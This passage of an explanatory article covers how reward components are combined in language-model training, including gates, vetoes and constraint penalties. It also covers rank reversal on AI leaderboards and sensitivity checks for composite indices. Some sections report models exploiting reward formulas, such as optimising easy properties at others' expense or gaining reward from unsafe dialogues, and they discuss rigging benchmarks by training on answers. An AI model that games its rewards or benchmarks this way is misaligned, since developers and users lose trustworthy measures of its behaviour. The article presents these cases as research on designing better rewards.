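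### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

The last column of that table shows the other remedy NVIDIA tested, which is a gate. The model earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct. In general, a gate on component k that depends on component l has the form

reward k = its usual value if component l is at least t, and 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold. With the gate in place, being brief is worth little on a problem the model can solve only by reasoning at length. These are the 7B model's results on AIME with a weight of 1:

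| Which short answers earn the length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO overlong | GDPO accuracy | GDPO overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only correct ones | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the original model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still below the original model's 85.6%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much overlong answers matter, but someone might want it. On the other four test sets, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.9 points. GRPO gained little from the gate on these sets and became less accurate on three of them.

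With the gate, changing the weight also began to have the effect a developer would expect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both methods.

The same gate would fix most of the problem with the invented mathematics reward. If only correct answers received credit for length, a wrong 1,000-word attempt would score 0.65 and "I don't know" would score 0.70. Giving up would then score higher on average only on problems the model solves less than about one time in 23, instead of one in five. The remaining gap exists because answers with no substance still get a slightly higher safety score.

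### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot reach

Changing the weights cannot solve every problem, because some good compromises score highest under no set of weights. Suppose a model can respond to a borderline request in three ways:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in full | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refuses | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives general information without the dangerous details | 0.45 | 0.45 |

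In a weighted average with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w, and the partial answer scores 0.45 for any w. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so the partial answer never scores highest. The geometric mean gives the partial answer 0.45 and the other two zero.

The three responses form a Pareto front, a set of options in which improving one component always means losing some of another. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which is about editing trained networks to meet requirements such as fairness, notes that a weighted sum cannot find solutions where the front bends inwards. The partial answer is one of these solutions. This limitation doesn't always matter in practice. In the paper's experiment on reducing bias, a method without it found a front similar to the weighted sum's, though with fewer settings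 to try.

A model's average scores can hide imbalance in its individual responses. A model that answers in full half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.50 on both components. It looks better than a model that scores 0.45 on both every time, even though it never balances the two. A developer who wants balance in every response therefore has to apply the rule for combining rewards to each response, not to the model's average scores.

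*SURF* (2026) lists several of the many alternatives to the weighted sum, including Tchebycheff scalarisation, which aims to reduce the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version handles Pareto fronts that bend inwards better than a weighted sum does, but still has trouble when the front also has gaps. The rules below are the most relevant to language-model rewards.

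| Rule | Formula for scores s₁, s₂ … sₙ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ | A strong component can make up for any weakness |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | One zero makes the whole reward zero |
| Soft minimum | −ln(e^(−s₁) + e^(−s₂) + … + e^(−sₙ)) | Strong components earn little credit for improving |
| Constraint | s₁ − λ × violation, with λ adjusted during training | Limits the average rate of violations, not each answer |
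| Gate | s₂ counts only if s₁ is at least t | The model earns nothing for s₂ until it can reach t |
| Veto | The task score if there is no violation, −λ if there is one | A slight violation costs as much as a terrible one |

### Rewards that favour the weakest component

The geometric mean penalises uneven reward scores, just as it penalises countries with uneven scores in the HDI. If four components score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the weak one by 0.1 adds 0.098 to the geometric mean, while raising a strong one by 0.1 adds 0.014. Either change adds 0.025 to the arithmetic mean. A model trained on the geometric mean therefore gains most from improving its lowest score.

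Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested this on drug design in *C-MORAL*. They trained language models to edit a molecule to improve its deficient properties while keeping its good ones and its basic structure much the same. They measured success by the share of molecules that met the improvement targets without spoiling the other properties. They estimated the properties with software rather than laboratory tests.

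They compared three ways of combining the properties' scores, under both GRPO and GDPO. The soft minimum is a smooth formula that depends mostly on the lowest input. For example, advantages of 2 and −1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but the soft minimum is −1.05 for the first pair and −0.19 for the second. They also tried scaling every property's score from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 at the target.

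| Training of the Mistral model | Success under GRPO | Success under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with a common scale | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than no training. Gao and colleagues say that the model optimised the easy properties to the detriment of the rest. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent this, and the model trained that way did worst. Giving each reward equal influence still allows a gain on one to offset a loss on another, so normalisation and aggregation are separate decisions.

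Gao and colleagues did not report results for the arithmetic mean with the common scale, so some of the 48.9% may come from better scaling rather than from the geometric mean. The S-shaped curve also removes the geometric mean's worst fault in training. Because the curve never reaches exactly zero, improving even a very poor molecule slightly can raise its reward slightly.

### A limit with an adjustable price

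A developer may have no exchange rate in mind for safety but may know what failure rate would be acceptable. The training problem is then to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping violations below a limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty for each violation and adjusts its size, λ, as training proceeds:

new λ = old λ + step size × (violation rate − limit), but never below zero

If the limit is 2% and the model violates the rules in 5% of its answers, λ rises after every round until the penalty for violations outweighs the reward they bring. If the rate falls below 2%, λ falls too. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applies this idea to language models, using separate models to score helpfulness and harm.

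The final value of λ is what economists call a shadow price, here the helpfulness the developer gives up for the last small reduction in violations. Ravallion's question of whether such a trade-off is sensible still applies, but the training process found this one from the limit the developer chose. The method's weakness is that it controls an average, so a model can meet a 2% limit with fifty trivial lapses or fifty disastrous ones unless the measure of harm distinguishes them. The penalty also responds only after violations have occurred, so the violation rate can swing above and below the limit.

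### Safety as one reward among several

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, raise a more basic objection to GDPO. Because GDPO treats safety as one reward among several, a high enough task score can outweigh a violation. They trained a model to act as a caregiver for people with dementia, played by another AI model. A violation might be telling a patient to take a second dose of pills. They point out that under GDPO, a dialogue that scores 8 for reaching its goal but includes a violation could have a higher advantage than a safe dialogue that scores 5.

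Normalising each reward separately can make this worse when violations are common. If one dialogue in a group of ten includes a violation, its normalised violation score is −3.0. If five do, each of the five scores only −1.0. In the second case, a dialogue that includes a violation but is one standard deviation above average on each of four task rewards would have a total advantage of +3, and training would make that dialogue more likely.

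Their method, T²-GRPO, uses a veto instead. An AI judge checks each dialogue for four kinds of serious violation. Dialogues keep their task advantage unless they contain a violation, in which case they get −16, whatever else they achieved. The task advantage can't go below −5, so every dialogue with a violation ranks below every one without. The veto is applied after normalisation, so it also works when all ten dialogues contain violations.

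T²-GRPO makes two other changes. It replaces z-scores with ranks, which are less sensitive to a single unusual dialogue, and it rewards each turn of the conversation that leaves the patient calmer or more cooperative. Song and colleagues tested the changes separately and together:

| Method | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Dialogues with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
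| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| All three changes (T²-GRPO) | 0.82 | 2.1% |

On its own, the veto cut violations by almost two-thirds and slightly lowered the quality of care, apparently by making the model more cautious. Combined with the other two changes, it did not measurably lower the quality of care. This is good evidence that a veto works better than treating safety as one more normalised reward. It is weaker evidence that a veto works better than a penalty in an ordinary sum, because the GRPO model's penalty was 5 and the veto's was 16, and a larger penalty might have brought the GRPO model's results closer to the veto's.

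Some violations remained even with the veto, because training makes bad dialogues less likely without ruling them out, and it can only discourage the violations that the judge detects.

### Gates that a weak model cannot pass

Gates and minimums can stop a model from learning, a problem that doesn't arise in an index for human readers. If a country scores zero on a strict index, its government can still see what is wrong. In GRPO, if every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Shen and colleagues note that this happens both when every answer succeeds and when every answer fails.

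Strict rules make the second case common. Suppose a rubric-based reward has a judge check each answer against five criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all five. If the model meets each criterion 30% of the time, independently, about one answer in 400 will succeed. In 96% of groups of 16 answers, none will succeed, so the model will learn from only one prompt in 26. If each criterion met earned a fifth of a point, nearly every group would contain differences to learn from. Using the lowest component score as the total has a similar fault, because improving any other component doesn't raise the reward while the weakest stays the same.

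The direction of a gate therefore matters. NVIDIA made the easier reward, for brevity, depend on correctness but put no condition on the harder reward, for correctness, so a model that was bad at mathematics could still earn credit for each right answer. If the researchers had rewarded correct answers only when they were short, a model that needed long reasoning would have had nothing to learn from until it happened to give an answer that was both short and correct.

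Partial credit is the other remedy, and a developer can set the weights so that it never outweighs success. Hu and colleagues give 0.60 to a program that passes every test. They also give a total of 0.40 for correct format, valid syntax, compiling and running, and up to 0.30 for resembling a reference solution. Only programs that pass can earn a bonus for speed. A failing program can therefore earn at most 0.70, and a passing one earns at least 1.00. A weak model still gets some credit for code that runs but fails the tests.

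That guarantee depends on adding the rewards before normalising. Suppose all 16 programs in a group run, eight pass every test, and none earns the speed bonus. One of the failing programs has a resemblance score of 0.52, and the other 15 programs have 0.50. With the same weights, GDPO would give that failing program a higher advantage than any of the eight that pass, because it normalises resemblance separately, which enlarges the 0.02 difference enough to outweigh passing the tests.

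## Why can adding or removing one model reverse the order of two others?

Suppose three AI models take two tests. A scores 80 and 60, B scores 70 and 70, and C scores 50 and 50. A rater applies min-max scaling to each test, giving the worst model in the sample 0 and the best 1, and then averages each model's results. B leads A by 0.83 to 0.75. The rater then adds model D, which is worse than both A and B on each test. The test scores of A and B haven't changed, but A now leads B by 0.92 to 0.83.

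| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Rescaled without D | Average | Rescaled with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 and 0.83 | 0.92 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 0.67 and 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 1.00 | 0.83 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.67 | 0.33 |
| D | 55 | 10 | | | 0.17 and 0.00 | 0.08 |

Adding D reverses the order of A and B because it changes the lower bound of test 2. D's 10 replaces C's 50 as the lowest score, which widens the range from 20 points to 60. B's 10-point lead over A on that test was worth 0.50 and is now worth 0.17. A's 10-point lead on test 1 is still worth 0.33, because D's 55 lies between the existing extremes. A point on test 2 is therefore worth two-thirds less than before, although both tests still have a nominal weight of one half. A and B tie at 70 on plain averages, so the rescaling alone puts B ahead without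 D and A ahead with D.

Decision theorists call this a rank reversal, and a small one occurs in the actual results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. With all models included, Llama 3.3 70B averages 0.473 on the eleven general benchmarks after rescaling, and Llama 3.1 405B averages 0.472. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, the 405B model leads by 0.401 to 0.398. The two are practically tied either way, but a published ranking would still put one above the other.

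Rank reversal can also happen during training with GDPO, because it normalises each reward within a group of answers. Suppose A, B, C and D are answers to one prompt, and the two tests are equally weighted rewards. In a group of A, B and C, B has a larger advantage (1.22) than A (0.87). When D is added, A has a larger advantage (1.66) than B (1.31). So whether training reinforces A or B more depends on the other answers in the group. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so A and B, which both total 140, get equal advantages in either group.

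### What Arrow's theorem covers

The rescaled average violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires the order of two options to depend only on how those two compare, not on any third option.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made the condition famous in 1950 with a theorem about voting. He proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking can satisfy independence and also meet four other requirements. The rule must work for any combination of votes and never produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. It must rank X above Y if every voter does, and it must not let any single voter always get their way.

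*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. A leaderboard that uses only the order of the models on each test must violate at least one of Arrow's requirements, and the usual rules violate independence.

The theorem doesn't cover a plain average of percentages, because the average uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. A model's average depends only on its own scores, so adding or removing one model cannot reverse the order of two others. But a plain average counts a point on one test as equal to a point on any other, which Zhang and Hardt criticise because points may be easier to gain on some tests than on others.

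Using magnitudes is not enough to escape Arrow's result. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if the overall ranking must stay the same whenever someone changes the unit or zero point of one voter's scale. Min-max over the sample has this property, since every rescaled score would stay the same if the rater marked test 2 out of 20 instead of 100. The method therefore appeals to people who don't want to decide what a point on each test is worth, but the same property prevents them from having independence. To get independence without letting one test decide everything, a builder has to choose an exchange rate between the tests that does not come from the sample.

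### The dispute over the analytic hierarchy process

Decision analysts argued for a long time about rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the mathematician Thomas Saaty's method for choosing between options such as job applicants or factory sites. The user compares the options in pairs on each criterion and judges, for example, that one is three times as good as another. The method converts these judgements into shares that add up to 1 on each criterion, then scores each option by the weighted sum of its shares.

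Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, started the dispute by showing that adding a copy of an existing option can change the order of the others. In an invented example with two equally weighted criteria, B is three times as good as A on the first, and A is two and a half times as good as B on the second. The options divide a fixed total on each criterion, so B's shares are 0.75 and 0.29 and A's are 0.25 and 0.71. B wins with an average of 0.52 to A's 0.48. If an exact copy of B is added, three options divide the same total. B's shares fall to 0.43 and 0.22, A's fall to 0.14 and 0.56, and A wins by 0.35 to 0.33.

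Saaty replied that some reversals are legitimate. His *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* gives the example of scarcity, where new options can change how much an existing criterion matters without adding a new criterion. A company that licenses several AI models might pay extra for the only one that handles Portuguese well, but stop once three others can. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) likewise accepts that ranks can change when people value options relative to one another.

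This defence is reasonable when rarity matters to the choice. It is much weaker for a safety rating, because a model that leaks medical records does the same harm however many other models leak them. Saaty's *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* also holds that independent options must keep their order unless a change in the set of options adds or removes criteria and changes judgements. D added no criterion and gave nobody a reason to care less about test 2, so the reversal in the opening example seems illegitimate by Saaty's own standard.

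Aires and Ferreira (2018) recount in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that Belton and Gear proposed dividing each option's value on a criterion by the best option's value instead of by the total. B then leads A by 0.70 to 0.67, and adding a copy of B doesn't change these scores. Saaty later adopted a similar "ideal mode". But a newcomer that is best on one criterion can still cause a reversal. If it is three times as good as B on the first criterion and no better than A on the second, A leads B by 0.56 to 0.37.

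*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) traces the problem to the link between normalisation and weights. When a criterion's scale changes, its weight has to change too. In the opening example, adding D tripled the range of test 2, so the rater would have to give that test three times the weight of test 1. B would then lead A again, by 0.92 to 0.88. The diagnosis is right, but a rater who corrects the weights every time a model is added is in effect using a fixed scale, which would be simpler to adopt openly.

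### Counting wins instead of points

A builder can avoid the question of scale by using only the order of the models on each test. On each test, the Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats. The average win rate divides those points by the number of comparisons, so the two rules produce the same ranking when there are no ties. Stretching a test's scale changes neither ranking, because the models stay in the same order on that test.

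Both rules still depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five. With only those two models, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. Then C joins:

| Model | Place on tests 1–3 | Place on tests 4–5 | Borda points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 6 | 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 7 | 70% |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2 | 20% |

B now leads, although A still beats B on three tests. C loses to B on all five tests but beats A on two of them, so it adds five wins to B's total and only three to A's.

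Copeland's rule compares the models one pair at a time. In the version used by *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a model gains a point for each rival against which it wins more tests than it loses, and loses a point for each rival against which it loses more than it wins. A beats both B and C by three tests to two, so it stays first. Copeland's rule can still reverse the order of two models when the pairwise results form a cycle.

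*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle in HELM results on the formal logic questions of MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. HELM is a Stanford project that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

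If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model has one win and one loss, so Copeland's rule gives all three a score of zero. Without GPT-3.5, GPT-4 would rank above Qwen1.5. Adding a second model with nearly the same results as GPT-3.5 would instead put Qwen1.5 ahead, because Qwen1.5 would beat both GPT-3.5 and the new model, while GPT-4 would lose to both.

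A builder could publish only the pairwise results. Adding a model can't change which of two others wins, but the results may not form a ranking because they can contain cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects when they searched across sets of three measures. Cycles are less common when the measures mostly agree. In their main tests, which mostly compared a handful of models at a time, three measures of accuracy never produced a cycle, while one measure of accuracy combined with time and length gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases.

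Some theorists consider full independence too demanding. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) discusses a weaker condition, which Copeland's rule satisfies. This condition prevents a change in the result between C and D from turning a win for A into a win for B, but it lets A's and B's results against C and D affect which of them wins. Football leagues work this way, and results against other opponents can be useful evidence. In the five-test example, though, B overtook A largely through easy wins over a model it beats on every test.

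### Reversals on AI leaderboards

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily other models could change the rankings on eleven leaderboards that used average win rates. On each leaderboard, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most change their order. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by half the length of this top-fifth list or more. Such a move could be as small as two places, because seven of the leaderboards had only 26 models, which put about five in the top fifth. The search also looked for the worst case, so the results don't show how far a model would typically move.

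Zhang and Hardt found that rankings were easier to disturb when the tests disagreed more about which models were best. The correlation was 0.50 or 0.61, depending on how they measured the disturbance. This is partly arithmetic, since adding a model can't change the order of two others if every test ranks those two the same way. The correlations were higher for leaderboards that average scores, at 0.77 and 0.96, but there they disturbed the ranking by replacing some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that test much as a lower weight would, so the higher correlations are evidence about changing weights more than about adding models.

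The models in that study are now old, but later work has found the same dependence. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without changing GPT-3.5's speed rank. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. This shows that reversals are possible in most subjects, but not how often an ordinary new model would cause one.

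Leaderboards based on human votes are affected too. People compare answers from two anonymous models, and a statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns their votes into one strength score per model. If a single strength per model explained people's preferences, leaving out some models would change the order of the rest only by chance. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method in effect ranks models by Borda count. In a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, including or excluding one family of models moved others by up to four places relative to the rest. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some but not all of these shifts.

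HELM's developers first ranked models by average win rate, because HELM's tests used different measures that were hard to average. In 2025 they switched to average scores for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, partly because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) describe this change in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, but they also found that win rates were harder to rig on a set of 24 reasoning tasks. A typical model would have to train on the answers to 22 of the tasks to come first by win rate, but on only 13 to come first by average score.

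### Keeping the order fixed

Fixed goalposts remove the dependence on other models. With goalposts of 0 and 100, A and B in the opening example tie at 0.70 whether or not D takes part. If test 2 consists of four-choice questions, the builder might raise its lower goalpost to 25, the score expected from guessing. B would then lead A by 0.65 to 0.63. The order now depends on an argument about guessing, which readers can examine. But the builder needs an argument of this kind for every component.

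A frozen reference set needs less justification. The builder takes the bounds from a fixed list of models and scores every new model against those bounds. If A, B and C are the references, B stays ahead of A, 0.83 to 0.75, and D gets −0.92. But the references become outdated. Once most new models beat all of them, win rates against them bunch near 100%, and replacing the references can change the order again.

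Freezing the references doesn't make the order correct either. In the five-test example, if C is the only reference, B has a win rate of 100% and A has 60%, even though A beats B on most tests. Adding or removing other models won't change that order, but the order depends on the choice of C as the reference.

For safety, a builder may not need a ranking. The builder can instead check whether each model meets an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on how other models score. If the pass mark is 65 on both tests, B passes both and A fails test 2, with or without D. The Shanghai laboratory uses its yellow and red lines to sort models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower.

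Thresholds ignore the differences between models on the same side of the line, and a small measurement error can move a model across it. Setting a threshold also requires evidence about what level is dangerous, which is harder to get than evidence about which of two models is better. The laboratory reported in 2025 that none of its models had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

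## How can a builder test how far a score depends on its own choices?

A builder can test one choice at a time, for example by recomputing Iceland's HDI without the cap on expected schooling, or with the arithmetic mean. But some choices affect the score only in combination, so statisticians prefer to vary them all together.

### Varying all the choices together

Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out a widely used method in 2005. Its first part, uncertainty analysis, finds how widely each unit's score or rank could vary:

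1. List the choices that someone could reasonably have made differently, such as which components to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalise, which weights to use and how to aggregate.
2. For each choice, list the defensible options, or a range if the choice is a number.
3. Pick an option for each choice at random, then recompute every unit's score and rank.
4. Repeat this many times, often thousands, and report the range of ranks each unit received.

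A builder with only a few options can compute the score for every combination instead of sampling combinations at random. Deciding which options are defensible is harder. A builder can make any index look fragile by including absurd options, or solid by leaving out inconvenient ones.

The second part, sensitivity analysis, finds which choices cause the variation. Take the two models from the earlier safety score. Model A scores 0.95 for refusing harmful requests, 0.60 for resisting tricks and 0.85 for truthfulness, while model B scores 0.80 on all three. B's total is 0.80 under any weights and any mean, so only A's total can change. Suppose the builder is undecided between the arithmetic mean and the minimum, and between equal weights and giving resistance to tricks four times the weight of each other test. A's total is then:

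| Aggregation rule | Equal weights | Four times the weight on resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The variance of these four totals is 0.0069. The first-order index of a choice is the share of that variance which the choice accounts for by itself:

first-order index = variance of the average total at each option / variance of all totals

A's total averages 0.75 under the arithmetic mean and 0.60 under the minimum, which gives the aggregation rule a first-order index of 82%. The total averages 0.70 under one set of weights and 0.65 under the other, which gives the weights an index of 9%. The remaining 9% comes from the interaction between the rule and the weights. The weights affect the total only when the builder uses the arithmetic mean, because the minimum does not use them.

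The total index includes a choice's interactions:

total index = average variance left when all other choices are fixed / variance of all totals

The total index is 91% for the aggregation rule and 18% for the weights. If a choice has a high first-order index, settling it would remove much of the uncertainty in the score. If a choice has a total index near zero, the builder can pick any option for it, because it hardly affects the score even in combination with other choices.

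Interactions between choices also occur in training. In NVIDIA's mathematics experiment, halving the weight on length barely changed the number of overlong answers. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering the weight had a steady effect. A builder who had varied only the weight might have concluded that it didn't matter.

Testing a reward takes much more computation than testing a published score. A new reward formula changes what the model learns, so each option needs its own training run, and a developer can try only a few.

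### Errors in the measurements

The same method can account for errors in the data if the builder adds a random error of plausible size to each measurement in every round. This matters most when an index sorts units into categories, because a small error can move a unit into a different category.

In 2011, Hendrik Wolff, Howard Chong and Maximilian Auffhammer examined how data revisions, formula changes and the cut-offs between categories affected countries' HDI classifications. They estimated that up to 34% of countries were in the wrong development category.

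A small change in one input can change a country's category. India's new score is 0.700, but if its life expectancy were a quarter of a year below the reported 72.5 years, its score would round to 0.699 and India would still be in the medium category.

### Comparisons that no weights can reverse

Random draws show how often an order changes, but a builder can sometimes prove that no set of weights would change it. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call a comparison fully robust if it holds under every possible set of weights. For a weighted sum, this is true exactly when the leading unit scores at least as high as the other on every component. If it scores lower on any component, putting all the weight on that component reverses the order.

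The dominance test also has the advantage of using only the order of the units on each component, so stretching or squeezing a component's scale doesn't change the result. It therefore suits letter grades, where nobody can say whether the step from D to C is as large as the step from B to A.

But the test is very strict. Few builders would defend an index of human development that put all its weight on income. Foster and colleagues therefore also measure how far the weights can move before a comparison fails. They mix the builder's weights with any other weights, giving the others a share ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 only the original weights count, and at ε = 1 any weights are allowed. The largest ε at which a comparison is sure to hold is

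largest ε = lead / (lead + largest contrary lead)

The lead is the gap between the two totals under the original weights. The largest contrary lead is the lower-ranked unit's biggest advantage on any one component. If X leads Y by 0.1 overall, but Y's biggest advantage is 0.3 on health, the largest ε is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. When the method was applied to the older HDI, which used an arithmetic mean, many comparisons were fully robust, but many among the top ten countries were not very robust.

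Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that it is hard to know how much confidence to place in the original weights. They propose agreeing on a lowest and a highest acceptable weight instead. With three components and limits of 25% and 50%, the most unequal weights allowed are 50%, 25% and 25%, in any order. The gap between two weighted sums is linear in the weights, so its smallest value is always at one of these extremes. The builder can therefore check whether one score stays above another under all allowed weights by testing only three sets. People may agree on such limits more easily than on a single best set of weights, though the limits are still a judgement about what matters.

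Fully robust comparisons are more common when components rank the units in similar ways. Foster, McGillivray and Seth study this link for the HDI and two other indices in *Composite Indices*. If every comparison in an index were fully robust, no component would ever contradict the overall order, and the builder could have ranked the units almost as well with one component. Robustness to weights is therefore partly the same property as the redundancy that McGillivray had earlier criticized in the HDI.

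### Forty-seven rankings of 135 countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI rates how governments protect people's rights as AI spreads. AI policy counts for 60% of the score, enabling conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and civil society involvement for 10%. A country then loses 4% of its score for one documented government use of an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk, and the penalty rises to 10% for four or more.

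*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that produced 47 rankings. Forty-two came from combining seven normalisation methods, three sets of weights and two aggregation rules. The other five used only how countries ranked on the components.

Changing the normalisation usually mattered least. Changing the weights mattered more, especially a switch to equal weights, which cut AI policy's weight from 60% to a third. Using a geometric mean changed the ranking most, because many countries have zeros or very uneven scores. It did so even after the team softened it by adding 50 to each pillar score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterwards. For two equally weighted pillars scoring 0 and 100, the softened version gives 37, the ordinary geometric mean gives 0 and the arithmetic mean gives 50.

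The published ranges of ranks, however, leave out the geometric mean. They come from 15 rankings that all use the arithmetic mean and a linear normalisation, with each country's highest and lowest ranks dropped. Adeleke and colleagues say this makes the ranges easier to interpret and keeps them consistent with the index's own method. But a range that leaves out the most influential choice understates how much the ranks depend on the builder. It would have been better to publish ranges both with and without the geometric mean.

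Even the narrower ranges are wide for some countries:

| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Germany | 6 | 6–8 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Norway's first place is robust to the choice of method. China's published rank is close to the best in its range and South Africa's is close to the worst, so the official method ranks China unusually high and South Africa unusually low. Their ranges overlap by 24 places, even though South Africa looks clearly behind China in the published ranks.

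Dropping any single indicator mattered much less. Dropping the most influential one, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, moved countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place each. The treatment of missing data had a larger effect on a few countries. Leaving missing values blank instead of estimating them moved Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine by at least ten places.

None of the listed variations changed the penalty for unacceptable uses of AI, which is 4% of a government's score. Someone could reasonably argue for taking away half the score instead, and the check doesn't show how that would affect the ranking.

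### Seventeen methods and ten invented countries

In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues compared 17 ways of building an index from the same data. They invented ten countries and gave each a figure for carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. Country C was the worst on both environmental measures, and country I was the worst on the other three.

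They compared each ranking with the arithmetic mean's using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, including the geometric mean (0.97) and the minimum (0.88). The exceptions were PROMETHEE (0.75), a method based on pairwise comparisons, and two methods that take their weights from the data, principal component analysis (0.55) and benefit of the doubt (0.56).

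Most of the disagreement was about the two lopsided countries, C and I. C ranked anywhere from first to last, and I from joint first to last. Countries with good social results tended to have bad environmental ones, so principal component analysis gave the environmental measures negative weights. This put C first and meant that a country could raise its score by polluting more. The benefit-of-the-doubt method let I count only its environmental results, which were the best of all. Without these two methods, C ranked between sixth and tenth and I between fifth and tenth.

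A method's label was a poor guide to its behavior. Copeland's rule is supposed to prevent strengths from making up for weaknesses, since it counts only the number of measures on which one country beats another. But it ranked C sixth, higher than most methods did, because it ignores how badly a country fails.

The geometric mean made little difference for the ten invented countries but mattered most in the Global Index on Responsible AI, probably because only two of the invented countries had a zero, while the real index has many zeros and uneven profiles. So a builder can't rely on someone else's finding that the aggregation rule matters little. High correlations can also hide large changes for a few units, and in a safety rating those may be the ones a reader most needs to know about.

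Da Silva Vieira and colleagues suggest four checks that a builder can run:

- State how far the formula lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and where the method deals with other requirements, such as minimum standards.
- Compare the ranking with those of the generalised mean, from the arithmetic mean down to the minimum, using the same weights. Report the closest match and how many units move.
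- Score a balanced profile and a lopsided one with the same arithmetic mean, and report what share of the balanced profile's score the lopsided one gets.
- Report the range of each unit's rank across all the defensible alternatives.

They recommend using the simplest formula if the ranges are narrow. If the ranges are wide, the builder should either publish them or group the units, and explain why it chose its formula.

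The third check needs no real data, but its result depends on where the scale starts. For one index that Italy's statistical office uses, the lopsided profile scores 62% as high as the balanced one on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% as high on the index's usual scale from 70 to 130.

### The AI Safety Index under other formulas

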